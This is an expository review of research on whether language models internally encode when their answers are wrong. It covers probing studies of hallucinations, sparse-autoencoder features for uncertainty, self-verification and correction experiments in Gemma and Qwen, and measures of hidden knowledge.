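A model can be wrong in different ways, and the difference shows when it answers the same question many times. Orgad and colleagues drew 30 answers to each trivia question at random instead of decoding greedily. Asked who wrote the novel *The Kill List*, Mistral-7b-instruct named more than twenty people and hit on the right one, Frederick Forsyth, once. Asked which letter appears in no US state's name, it said Q fifteen times and X fifteen times. (The answer is Q.)

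The researchers sorted questions by these patterns, allowing some overlap. They then trained probes to predict the pattern from the hidden states of a single greedy answer. The table shows the range of AUROC values across the four models.

| Pattern in 30 answers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Declines to answer at least half the time | 0.85–0.88 |
| Gives the right answer at least half the time | 0.81–0.88 |
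| Gives the same wrong answer at least half the time | 0.59–0.67 |
| Gives a right and a wrong answer about equally often | 0.61–0.68 |
| Gives more than ten different answers | 0.84–0.90 |

So the hidden states from one answer carry information about the answers the model would give on other attempts. Orgad and colleagues suggest matching the remedy to the type of error, for instance by looking up documents when the model is likely to repeat the same mistake.

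The probes work best when the model has no settled answer, and much worse when it keeps repeating the same wrong one. This matters because repeated errors are the hardest to catch by other means, since asking again produces the same answer. The weakness varies by task. Probes identified consistently wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90 on Winobias and 0.69 to 0.91 on arithmetic. On trivia, though, much of the error signal may reflect how much the model's answers vary.

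### Choosing among thirty answers

In one experiment, Orgad and colleagues used the probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to each question, keeping the one it rated most likely to be right. When they asked Mistral-7b-instruct which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000, it answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon once. Blaenavon is right, and the probe gave it the highest score. When they asked which star became famous for extravagant hats after the film *Down Argentina Way*, the model answered Betty Grable 27 times and Carmen Miranda once. The probe again chose the right answer, Miranda.

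These examples are selected successes, but the probe also did better on average. On trivia questions that the model mostly got wrong but answered correctly at least once, the probe's choice was right 53% of the time, compared with 11% for greedy decoding and 0% for the most frequent answer. Where a right and a wrong answer were about equally common, the probe's choice was right 78% of the time, compared with 32% for greedy decoding. Over all trivia questions, accuracy was 63% with greedy decoding, 67% with the most frequent answer, and 71% with the probe.

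The gain from using the probe to choose an answer depends on the model. For the untuned Mistral-7b, the probe's choice was right on 62% of trivia questions, slightly below greedy decoding at 63% and a majority vote at 65%. Even in Mistral-7b-instruct, on questions that the model usually got right, the probe's choice was right 89% of the time, compared with 99% for a majority vote.

The 53% should also be compared with the result of random scoring rather than with the share of right answers among the samples in that group, about 15%, because a probe can ignore how often an answer occurs. If the only candidates are Caerleon and Blaenavon, a probe that scored the two names at random would choose the rare one half the time. But it would also reject the model's answer half the time on questions the model usually gets right, and the real probe kept most of those answers. The real probe's scores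 therefore carry information about which answer is right, though less than the 53% alone suggests.

Every candidate answers the same question, so a difference in difficulty can't explain why Blaenavon outscored Caerleon. The hidden states contained information that distinguished the two answers, but the model's choice of words did not reflect it.

The probe could select Blaenavon only because random sampling had produced that name in a separate run. In human terms, this is closer to recognising an answer than to recalling it, and it depended on a probe that people had trained with thousands of labelled answers. The experiment does not show that Blaenavon was present in the hidden states while the model was writing "Caerleon", so it does not establish that the model knew the answer all along. A news notice from the Technion, the Israeli university where several of the researchers work, described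 the models as choosing not to correct themselves (*AI Knows When It's Wrong, But Doesn't Correct Itself*, 2025), but the experiment did not test whether they made such a choice.

Orgad and colleagues present the selection as a diagnostic tool. They suggest that a model's training to predict likely text may outweigh whatever it encodes about truth. In *Inside-Out*, team member Zorik Gekhman and others later turned the idea into a formal measure of hidden knowledge. The probe might also be responding to surface features of the right answers. Villuri and colleagues test this possibility using the same choice of tokens and layers.

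### Recall without truth

The low scores for repeated trivia errors may mean that the probes detect whether the model is drawing on stored associations, rather than whether its answer is correct. These associations usually produce right answers but sometimes produce wrong ones. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for this view.

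Cheang and colleagues start from an account of how models recall facts. Given "Barack Obama was born in the city of", the early layers gather information about Obama at the tokens of his name. In the middle layers, attention carries that information to the end of the prompt, and the late layers extract the city, Honolulu. But Obama's name also often occurs alongside Chicago. That association produces a true ending to "Barack Obama studied in the city of" but a false one to the sentence about his birth. Cheang and colleagues call the false ending an *associated hallucination* because it comes from a real link in the training text. If the model has stored nothing about a Brenda Johnston and says she was born in Portland, that answer is an *unassociated hallucination*.

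To sort real errors into these groups, they blocked attention to the tokens of the person's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If P is the list of next-token probabilities before blocking, Q the list after it, and M their average, the change is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

JS = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

Suppose only two answers are possible. If blocking the name lowers the probability of one from 90% to 10%, the divergence is 0.37. If it lowers the probability only to 80%, the divergence is 0.01. Cheang and colleagues used the average divergence for right answers as the threshold. They classified wrong answers above it, which depended heavily on the name, as associated and the rest as unassociated.

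Two models were given 12,293 unfinished sentences about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. Llama-3-8B completed 3,506 correctly and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors. The table gives the AUROC for each detector, trained on equal numbers of correct answers and errors of one kind.

| Detector | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the prompt, Llama | 0.69 | 0.93 |
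| Probability of the answer, Llama | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Probe at the end of the prompt, Mistral | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer, Mistral | 0.46 | 0.89 |

Comparing repeated answers helped no more. It separated Llama's associated errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.84 for unassociated errors. Both probes beat output probability on associated errors, so the hidden states carry some extra information about them. But an AUROC of 0.69 is far below what the probes achieve when the model has nothing to recall.

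Training the model to decline had a similar limit. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 it had got right. It then refused 82% of the new questions on which it had made unassociated errors. It refused only 28% of those on which it had made associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions that had produced such errors.

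Some of this overlap follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. Right answers depend strongly on the person's name, and an error counted as "associated" if it did too. The researchers acknowledge this for their results on the flow of attention, but they found the same pattern when they disturbed the hidden states directly, at the name and at the end of the prompt. Near the end of the network, the hidden states for unassociated errors stayed fairly similar to one another, while those for associated errors spread out and mixed with those for right answers.

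Associated errors made up only 16% of Llama's errors, but they were more common for well-known people. They accounted for 14% of all answers about the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, and nearly a third of the wrong ones, compared with 1% of all answers about the least-viewed subjects. A familiarity signal would therefore miss this kind of mistake about famous people.

An experiment supports the idea that associations cause the difficulty. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) wrote biographies of 20,000 invented people, giving each a birth city, university, employer and other details. A person's surname determined each detail with probability ρ, and otherwise the detail was random. They trained small models on these texts, varying only ρ. As ρ rose towards 0.9, linear probes and several measures of confidence became much worse at detecting false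 answers.

The same trend appeared when GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B answered real factual questions. Wang and colleagues could not set ρ for these questions, so they measured how often the names in the question and in the model's answer occur in the same Wikipedia articles. Most detectors were barely better than chance in the group with the most overlap. The real questions also differ in ways other than overlap, so the invented biographies are better evidence about cause.

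### Features for doubt and features for error

Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors. Another approach is to sort the contents of the hidden states, using a *sparse autoencoder*: a small network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, out of many thousands. A hidden state x then becomes approximately

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where b is a constant, each d is a feature's direction, each z is how active that feature is, and most of the z values are zero. To suppress feature i, researchers subtract zᵢdᵢ from x and let the model continue.

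Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, applied this to Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large exam covering many subjects. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the four answer probabilities, H = −Σ p ln p, which is 0 if the model gives one option all the probability and 1.39 if it rates all four equally. They called the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy "confident" and the quarter with the highest "uncertain", and left out the middle half.

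A feature counts as linked to uncertainty if it was more active when the model was uncertain and right than when it was confident and right. It counts as linked to incorrectness if it was more active when the model was confident and wrong than when it was confident and right. In Llama, 700 features were linked only to uncertainty, 255 only to incorrectness, and 102 to both.

The groups behaved very differently when Patel and colleagues suppressed them:

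- Suppressing uncertainty features could do serious damage. The worst single feature, in Llama's last layers, cut accuracy by 10.2 percentage points.
- Suppressing incorrectness features did almost nothing. Of the 137 tested in Llama, 68% had close to no effect on accuracy, and the average change was −0.03 points. In Gemma, 42% of 195 had no effect and the average was −0.01.
- Suppressing 55 of the mixed features together raised Llama's accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and cut its average entropy from 0.82 to 0.21. Suppressing random features changed neither by much.

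The incorrectness features also predicted errors poorly, scoring near chance. Three mixed features from a single layer predicted whether Llama was right with an AUROC of 0.79, close to the 0.81 from the entropy of its answer. Patel and colleagues used these three features to decide which questions Llama should answer. When it answered only the 53% it was predicted to be most likely to get right, its accuracy was 81%. When the researchers instead offered "I don't know" as a fifth option, Llama answered 91% of the questions and its accuracy rose only from 62% to 64%. Using the three features to select a similar share of questions, 90%, raised accuracy to 66%.

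This supports the suspicion that error probes mostly detect uncertainty, because individual features carried little information about correctness when the researchers held confidence fixed. But it doesn't show that models lack a separate error signal. The incorrectness group was unstable. When the researchers divided the questions at the median entropy and kept the middle half, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features stayed in the group, and most of the others became mixed. They also tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, so some will have passed by chance.

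This method could miss a signal spread over many features, since Patel and colleagues suppressed the incorrectness features one at a time. In the much older model GPT-2 small, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that no single feature explained as much as 6% of the variation in correctness, while linear probes explained over 35%. Deleting a feature that only records that the chosen option is wrong could also leave accuracy unchanged, because such a feature need not affect the choice. It might still affect whether the model later retracts the answer, which a multiple-choice test can't measure.

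### The reply still open

Cheang and colleagues read the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written a name or a date. Orgad and colleagues found the strongest signal later, at the exact answer. At the end of the prompt, the hidden state may look the same whether the model is about to write the wrong father's name or is recalling a fact. Once the model has written the name, its later layers can compare that name with other information they hold about the person, and a probe might pick up a mismatch. Cheang and colleagues' results don't rule this out. They also cover only four kinds of fact about people, so they don't show whether the arithmetic and common-sense signals are related to recall.

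The choice between Caerleon and Blaenavon is the best evidence for this reply. Both answers respond to the same question about the same subject, so familiarity with the subject can't distinguish them. But nobody sorted those errors by association, and the rare right answers that the probe found may have been cases where the common wrong answer was a weak guess.

Luo and colleagues probed the exact answer tokens in 12 models to predict whether each answer was correct. They then blocked attention to the key words of the question and checked whether the prediction changed. For some answers it did, so the prediction had depended on the question. For others it stayed the same, even when the researchers removed the question entirely and gave the model only its own answer. Those predictions can't have depended on whether the answer fitted the question, except where the answer repeated the question.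 They must have relied on something in the answer's text, such as how plausible it was on its own.

Probe verdicts that depended on the question were more common for popular subjects, and answers with such verdicts were more often right. The model may be comparing its answer with stored facts when it has them. Equally, the probe may be detecting recall, because blocking the question's key words also cuts the model off from the subject it uses for recall. Cheang and colleagues used nearly the same intervention to define an associated error.

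A direct test would combine the two methods. It would sort wrong answers by how much they depend on the subject, then probe them at the exact answer instead of the end of the prompt. If the AUROC for associated errors rose from 0.69 to about 0.9, the model would be representing an error that the probe could not detect before the model wrote the answer. If the AUROC stayed at 0.69, the objection would also apply to probes of the answer's own words.

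## A confidence signal stored just after the answer

Once an answer is complete, a model can compare it with the question. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, looked for the result of that comparison in the hidden state of a single token, the line break after the answer. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, argues that this state carries information about whether the model will reject its answer and whether it could find a better one. Their evidence is strong for the first claim but weak for the second.

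### First-order and second-order confidence

The argument borrows a distinction from research on human decisions. In *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017), a person judges whether something is moving left or right. The evidence is a noisy number X, which averages +1 for rightward movement and −1 for leftward movement. The person answers "right" if X is above zero and "left" otherwise. In a *first-order* model, confidence comes from the same number:

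P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2X/σ²))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If σ is 1 and X is 0.5, the person answers "right" with a confidence of 0.73. If X is −0.5, the person answers "left" with the same confidence. Confidence can't fall below 0.5, because the person always gives the answer that the evidence favours. The person can therefore be unsure of an answer but can never conclude that it was wrong.

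In a *second-order* model, a person judges confidence by combining a second, partly independent sample of evidence with knowledge of which answer they gave. The second sample can contradict the answer, so confidence can fall below 0.5. Fleming and Daw also describe an intermediate, *postdecisional* model, in which evidence that arrives after the choice is added to the earlier evidence. If the person answers "right" at X = 0.5 and then receives new evidence of −1.5, the total is −1 and confidence in "right" drops to 0.12. Detecting an error therefore rules out the simplest first-order model but doesn't prove that a system is second-order.

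Kumaran and colleagues treat the probability of the answer's tokens as a language model's first-order signal. Their models used greedy decoding, so this signal always favours the answer the model wrote and can't identify a better one. The signal can still be low, because a trivia question has many possible answers and the most likely one may have a probability of only 0.2. A first-order system could then report that its answer is probably wrong, but not which answer is better. The argument is therefore less strict for trivia than for a choice between two options.

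They compare the second-order alternative to human memory: someone who can't recall a name may still recognise that a suggested name is wrong.

### Answer, verification and second attempt

The main experiment used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers, and 7,227 TriviaQA questions. It had three steps:

1. The model gave a short answer without any reasoning and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
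2. In a new prompt, the model saw the question and its answer and wrote Y or N to say whether the answer was correct.
3. The model saw the question, its answer and its verdict, and gave the answer it now believed to be correct.

In the second step, a line break separates the answer from the instruction to verify it. A hidden state contains nothing from later tokens, so the state at the line break can reflect the question and the whole answer, but not the request for a verdict. If a probe can predict the verdict from that state, the model must have done much of the evaluation before processing the request. However, the model computes this state while processing its answer a second time, after the words "Your answer", which may suggest that an evaluation will follow.

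Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first attempt to 79.2% on the second, a net gain of about 267 questions. The model used greedy decoding both times, so the gain can't come from random sampling. But the first answer had to be brief, while the second was usually longer and often included some reasoning, which may explain part of the gain. Kumaran and colleagues report no comparison in which the model simply answered the question again at length.

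### How well the model judges its answers

The model endorsed 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Two measures from signal detection theory separate its ability to tell them apart from its general tendency to say yes:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of right answers the model endorses and F is the share of wrong ones. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Here z(0.98) is 2.05 and z(0.68) is 0.47, which gives a d′ (pronounced "d-prime") of 1.58 and a *criterion* c of −1.26. The published values, 1.67 and −1.34, differ partly because z changes quickly near 100%, where rounding a share can shift the result. A d′ of zero would mean the model endorsed right and wrong answers equally often. A negative criterion means the model leans towards yes, and a criterion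 of zero would mean it leaned neither way.

With the same d′ and a neutral criterion, the model would endorse about 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. It would catch about 1,400 of its 1,764 errors instead of 540, but it would also reject about 1,100 right answers instead of roughly 100. With its actual criterion, the model rarely rejects an answer, but it is usually right when it does.

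Kumaran and colleagues also gave the model wrong answers that GPT-4o had written for 1,929 of the questions, labelled "The candidate's answer".

| Wrong answer shown | Endorsed | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 59% | 1.78 | −1.14 |
| Plausible alternative | 31% | 2.57 | −0.78 |
| Related but clearly wrong | 11% | 3.07 | −0.33 |
| Unrelated | 2% | 5.08 | −0.14 |

The model leans less towards yes as the answers become less plausible. The leaning may also depend on whether the model treats the answer as its own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) studied how choosing an answer makes models more confident in it. The test with GPT-4o's answers can't separate the effect of plausibility from that of ownership, because it changed both the answer and the label. The model's own errors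 are also a selected sample of wrong answers, since the model already found each one likely.

### Predicting the verdict

Kumaran and colleagues trained linear probes on the layer-30 hidden state at the line break. They compared the probes with the best combination of signals from the model's behaviour, such as its verbal confidence and the log-probability of its answer. For the last two rows of the table, the comparison also included the logit margin between Y and N.

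| What the probe predicts | AUROC from behaviour | AUROC from the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict, all answers | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| Verdict, wrong answers only | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether the model changes a wrong answer | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether a changed wrong answer becomes right | 0.475 | 0.614 |

Among wrong answers (second row), log-probability barely predicted which ones the model would reject (0.530). Verbal confidence was a better predictor (0.703), and the probe predicted the verdicts almost perfectly. The verdict therefore depends on more than the answer's probability, and it is mostly determined before the model is told to verify the answer.

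The probe's advantage over verbal confidence should be interpreted with some caution. Verbal confidence came from a separate prompt and had only ten levels, while the probe was trained on the verdicts and took 5,376 numbers as input. Verbal confidence also varies between prompts. In an earlier paper from the group, two ratings of the same answers had a correlation of only 0.63.

The 0.958 measures how well the probe predicts the model's verdict, not how well it predicts whether the answer is right. The model endorses 68% of its errors, so a perfect predictor of its verdicts would miss those errors too. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the logit margin between Y and N, but at only 0.46 with whether the answer was correct. Verbal confidence (0.74) did no better than log-probability (0.76) at separating right answers from wrong ones.

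### Predicting whether a correction will succeed

The model changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had endorsed, 856 in all. About a third of the new answers were right, whether or not the model had rejected the old one. Its verdict therefore affected whether it tried again, but not whether it then succeeded. Verbal confidence didn't predict success either (0.524).

The probe's AUROC of 0.614 is above chance but modest. Assuming normally distributed scores, it corresponds to a d′ of about 0.4, compared with 1.67 for the model's verdicts. If one used the probe to select the more promising half or so of the revisions, the share that succeeded would rise from about 33% to about 41%.

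The comparison with 0.475 also makes the probe look better than it is, because 0.475 is below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A classifier given only word counts and the lengths of the question and answer predicted whether second answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.585. Kumaran and colleagues rightly call this near chance, but the probe's 0.614 is not much higher. They don't say whether the 0.585 was measured on the same 856 cases. If it was, the difference could easily be due to chance, since the standard error of an AUROC on that many cases is about 0.02.

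Another explanation is that the probe detects how well the model knows the subject of the question, without evaluating the particular answer. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question and measured the model's knowledge by the share that were right, following the idea of P(IK). The probe still improved predictions after they included this measure. However, they don't report the result separately for the 856 changed wrong answers, where the claim matters most. They also found that the probe's direction for the verdict was almost at right angles to the direction for P(IK), but this isn't evidence about the direction for successful corrections.

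The control position doesn't show whether the signal concerns the question or the answer. It was the third token of the question, by which point the model has usually read too little to know what the question is about. A probe at the last token of the question would be a better comparison. If it also reached about 0.61, the signal would concern the question and not the answer.

Predictions were much better when the model replaced GPT-4o's wrong answers, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.86. But the model had already answered most of these questions correctly on its own, and 83% to 89% of its replacements were right. So a probe could succeed here by detecting which questions the model can answer, which is easier than predicting when it will recover from its own mistake.

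### Other models and tasks

Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model from Alibaba, behaved similarly. Its accuracy rose from 58.5% to 63.2%, and it endorsed 95% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, so both models lean towards yes. The probe predicted the model's verdicts on wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.917, compared with 0.646 for predictions from behaviour. It predicted whether corrections would succeed with an AUROC of 0.679, compared with 0.575 from behaviour, which is better than Gemma's result but still weak.

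Kumaran and colleagues also tested Gemma on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). They analysed only the 3,395 neutral cases, because the model almost never changed its answer on the others. Its verdicts on the neutral cases were poor, with a d′ of 0.53, and verbal confidence barely predicted them. The probe predicted the verdicts with an AUROC of 0.868 and the success of corrections with an AUROC of 0.862. The second result is limited by the small number of labels, since a model that drops one wrong label has only two left. Choosing between them is much easier than finding a forgotten name, and some information about the right label would be enough to predict success.

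The probes also transferred unevenly between the tasks. One trained on verdicts in MNLI predicted verdicts on trivia with an AUROC of 0.934, but one trained on trivia reached only 0.587 on MNLI. Probes for whether the model would successfully correct a wrong answer transferred at close to chance in both directions (0.547 and 0.477). The signal for whether the model will accept an answer may therefore be partly general, but the experiments found no general signal for whether it can fix a wrong one.

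### Restoring and erasing the signal

To test whether the model uses the state at the line break, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the input for each answer token with an average from other questions. This removed the information about which answer Gemma was judging, and its d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09 on a set of 1,000 questions. They then restored the original hidden state at one token and one layer at a time. Restoring the answer's last token at layer 15 raised d′ to 1.23. Restoring the line break at layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering about three-quarters of the loss. Restoring the prompt's last token, where the model gives its verdict, raised it to 1.25 at layer 35. Information about the answer therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the prompt's last token.

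A probe could also predict the verdict from the token right after the line break, but restoring that token had no effect on the result.

Erasing the state at the line break by replacing it with an average, however, left d′ almost unchanged at every layer. Erasing the state at the answer's last token lowered d′ to −0.21 at layer 22, but by layer 30 it did not lower it. At layer 27, d′ was 0.82 when only the last token's state was erased and 0.31 when the line break's was erased as well. The line break therefore holds a backup of information that is also present elsewhere, and the model can reach its verdict without it.

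In Qwen, hiding the answer lowered d′ only from 1.44 to 0.83, so more than half of the model's apparent ability to detect errors remained. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the model inferred from the question alone how likely it was to be wrong. The same confound affects probes applied before the answer.

Restoring a hidden state can't show whether it contains a judgement of the answer or just the answer's identity, which later layers could use to compute a judgement. The group's earlier paper, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), addressed this problem for verbal confidence. The researchers took the state at the line break from a question on which Gemma had low confidence and inserted it into a question on which Gemma had high confidence. Gemma's stated confidence fell more than when the inserted state came from another high-confidence question.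 The reverse swap raised Gemma's stated confidence. The question and answer in the prompt stayed the same, so the line break must carry some information about confidence that transfers between questions.

That paper also tested whether the model works out its confidence only when the prompt asks for it, or earlier, storing the result for later use. Steering supported the second possibility. The researchers averaged the hidden states for 25 answers that Gemma had rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 it had rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the difference reflected confidence rather than correctness. Adding this vector at the line break raised the model's stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. Steering one token after the line break had no effect. At the last token before the model gives its rating, the effect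 peaked at later layers, 30 to 35.

The researchers then blocked attention between particular tokens. With a short prompt, preventing the final token from attending to the line break changed about 21% of the ratings. Preventing it from attending to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. With a longer prompt, preventing the final token from attending directly to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information also travelled through the many instruction tokens. In these prompts, the model probably bases its ratings mainly on the stored confidence signal, but it may also use other information.

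Six measures based on the answer's log-probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in verbal confidence, and the state at the line break explained a further 38%. The main results also held in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons before it answers. The one exception was that erasing the line break did not disrupt its ratings, apparently because the reasoning text carried the same information.

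### What the model can be said to know

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the signal encodes "whether the model has the knowledge to fix" an error. There is weak evidence from trivia that a probe can decode this, though the signal may come from the question. There is no direct evidence that the model uses it. None of the restoring or erasing experiments measured whether corrections succeeded, and the model's revisions were no more successful after a rejection than after an endorsement. Neither the model's confidence nor its verdict predicted which errors it would fix. The results are compatible with a model that tends to recover more often on familiar questions and carries a trace of that familiarity after its answer.

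The claim that models have a second-order system for confidence is better supported but still goes beyond the data. Verdicts depend on more than the answer's log-probability, but the model has processed the finished answer further by the time it reaches the line break, so the results also fit Fleming and Daw's postdecisional model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets a stricter condition for introspection, which is that a hidden state must represent something about another of the model's states, not just vary with it. The paper gives the example of a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state exceeds a certain size. The program's reports could be accurate even though it has no representation of itself. The probe results don't rule out a comparably simple mechanism behind the verdicts.

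It is also unclear what the stored signal measures. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma on multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. Steering its confidence up made it abstain less often, and steering it down made it abstain more often. So confidence affects what the model does, but a signal can affect behaviour without reliably indicating whether an answer is correct.

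In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question and rated their confidence on a ten-level scale, and only later learned that they could withhold the answer from a user. In four models and two sets of questions, the rating was a better predictor of whether the model would withhold its answer than of whether the answer was right, by 0.05 to 0.26 AUROC. The probability of the chosen option usually predicted both about equally well. After Kumaran removed the part of the rating that overlapped with this probability, the remainder still predicted the model's decision but predicted correctness at close to chance.

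The hidden state after the answer showed the same pattern in two Gemma models. It already carried information about the later decision to withhold the answer, in a direction almost at right angles to the one for correctness. Kumaran therefore describes verbal confidence as a sign of how ready the model is to commit to its answer. This fits the earlier results, in which the probe's predictions matched the model's verdicts far better than the verdicts and confidence matched the truth.

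A model's readiness to endorse an answer can help reveal errors because models are often less ready to endorse false answers. This is why Gemma's few rejections were mostly justified. But *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) points out that models pick up falsehoods from their training texts and can be just as sure of them as of facts, in which case the internal signal may be the same for both. This could explain many of the errors that Gemma endorsed, and it agrees with Cheang and colleagues' finding that mistakes based on strong associations resemble correct recall.

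## Is the knowledge hidden, or misread at the output?

Gemma's tendency to answer "yes" hid part of its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The same could be true whenever a probe outperforms a model's own answers. The output scores may contain the information, but the rule that turns scores into words may discard it. Another possibility is that the scores lack the information and only a probe can recover it. Two experiments measured this gap and reached nearly opposite conclusions. In one, a probe gave its top rank to some answers that the models almost never produced. In the other, changing a single number fixed much of what was wrong with a model's answers.

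### An early comparison of probes and answers

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of getting an answer from the early open models GPT2-XL and GPT-J. One is to take the answer the model gives the higher probability, and the other is to train a linear probe to judge each answer from the model's hidden states. In the paper's example, the model answers "yes" to "Is Sting a police officer?" with probability 0.70, while the probe gives that answer a 0.1 chance of being correct.

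The probes were more accurate, but the margin varied greatly. For GPT-J, the probe scored 62.5% against 61.8% on yes-or-no questions from web searches, 88.6% against 84.1% on science exam questions, and 71.0% against 50.4% on CREAK, a set of true and false claims.

Some researchers had compared such disagreements to lying. Liu and colleagues sorted them into three kinds:

- *Confabulation*: the model is confident and wrong, while the probe is unsure.
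- *Heterogeneity*: the probe and the model do well on different questions.
- "*Deception*": both are confident, the model is wrong and the probe is right. (The quotation marks are theirs, since they do not claim that the model intends anything.)

Only CREAK produced many cases of the last kind, and the probe made many errors there too. In most other cases, either the probe or the model was uncertain, and much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration. A weighted average of the probe's and the model's probabilities beat the probe alone in four of six comparisons, so the model's outputs held some information that the probe missed.

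The probe also had an advantage in the comparison because it had learned from thousands of labelled examples, while the model answered without any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on correct question-and-answer pairs, the model beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on the science questions and 4.0 on CREAK, but lost by 1.7 on the web questions.

### Knowledge as ranking

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed a definition of knowledge that does not depend on a single reply. It requires a set of plausible answers to a question, some right and some wrong, and a score for each answer. The model's knowledge according to that score is

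K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

K is like an AUROC calculated within one question. The strict version, K*, is 1 if every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and 0 otherwise. The full definition averages K over different wordings of the question, but the experiment used only one wording.

*External* scores use only the model's token probabilities, while *internal* scores may also use its hidden states. A model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if an internal score gives a clearly higher average K than every external score does.

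Gekhman and colleagues illustrate this by asking Gemma 2 9B, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

| Answer | In fact | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | right | ≈0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | right | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | wrong | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | wrong | ≈0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
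| BMW | wrong | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | wrong | ≈0 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight right-wrong pairs. When the answers are ranked by the model's probability of writing them, "Volvo" comes above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K is 3/8. The probe orders all eight pairs correctly, so its K is 1. But it gives no answer a score above 0.5, so the usual cut-off would reject all six, and it scores "Volvo" only 0.015 above "BMW Group". K doesn't reflect either fact because it depends only on the order of the scores.

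Gekhman and colleagues used about 1,700 questions asking who a person's spouse is, who makes a product, which label a musician records for, or who wrote a book. They drew 1,000 answers to each question from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and another language model graded them. For 64% of questions, the reference answer was not among the samples, so they added it by hand.

The probe was trained only on questions the model could already answer. Each training pair combined the model's correct greedy answer with a wrong answer to the same question, sampled with much more randomness. This was meant to stop the probe from learning which subjects the model knows about, a familiarity signal that complicates many other probes.

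The probe gave a higher average K than any external score in all twelve combinations of model and question type. The relative gap averaged 40% (for example, a K of 0.70 rather than 0.50) and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True), the model's own check of an answer, was always the best external score, so the models were better at checking answers than at producing them.

### Answers that never appear

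For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one, although the model had never produced it. That share fell to 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

"Never" here means rarely. An answer with a probability of 0.3% would appear at least once in 1,000 samples about 95% of the time, so the missing answers probably had lower probabilities. Their absence still limited accuracy. Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly, and choosing the sample the probe scored highest raised this to 23.7%. If the samples had always included the reference answer, this method would have answered 32.0% correctly.

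The model assigned these answers very low probability, yet the probe ranked them first, which is strong evidence that the probe has not just learned to favour likely text. Its scores might still partly reflect how well-formed an answer looks, because the reference answers are tidy names from a database, while the wrong answers are samples from the model. In training, too, the right answers came from greedy decoding and the wrong ones from highly random sampling. Gekhman and colleagues do not compare the probe with a score based on the answer's text alone.

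Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested for inaccessible facts without a probe by giving a model the first token of the right answer and letting it continue. In 16 open models of up to 72 billion parameters, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on questions whose answers were at least two tokens long.

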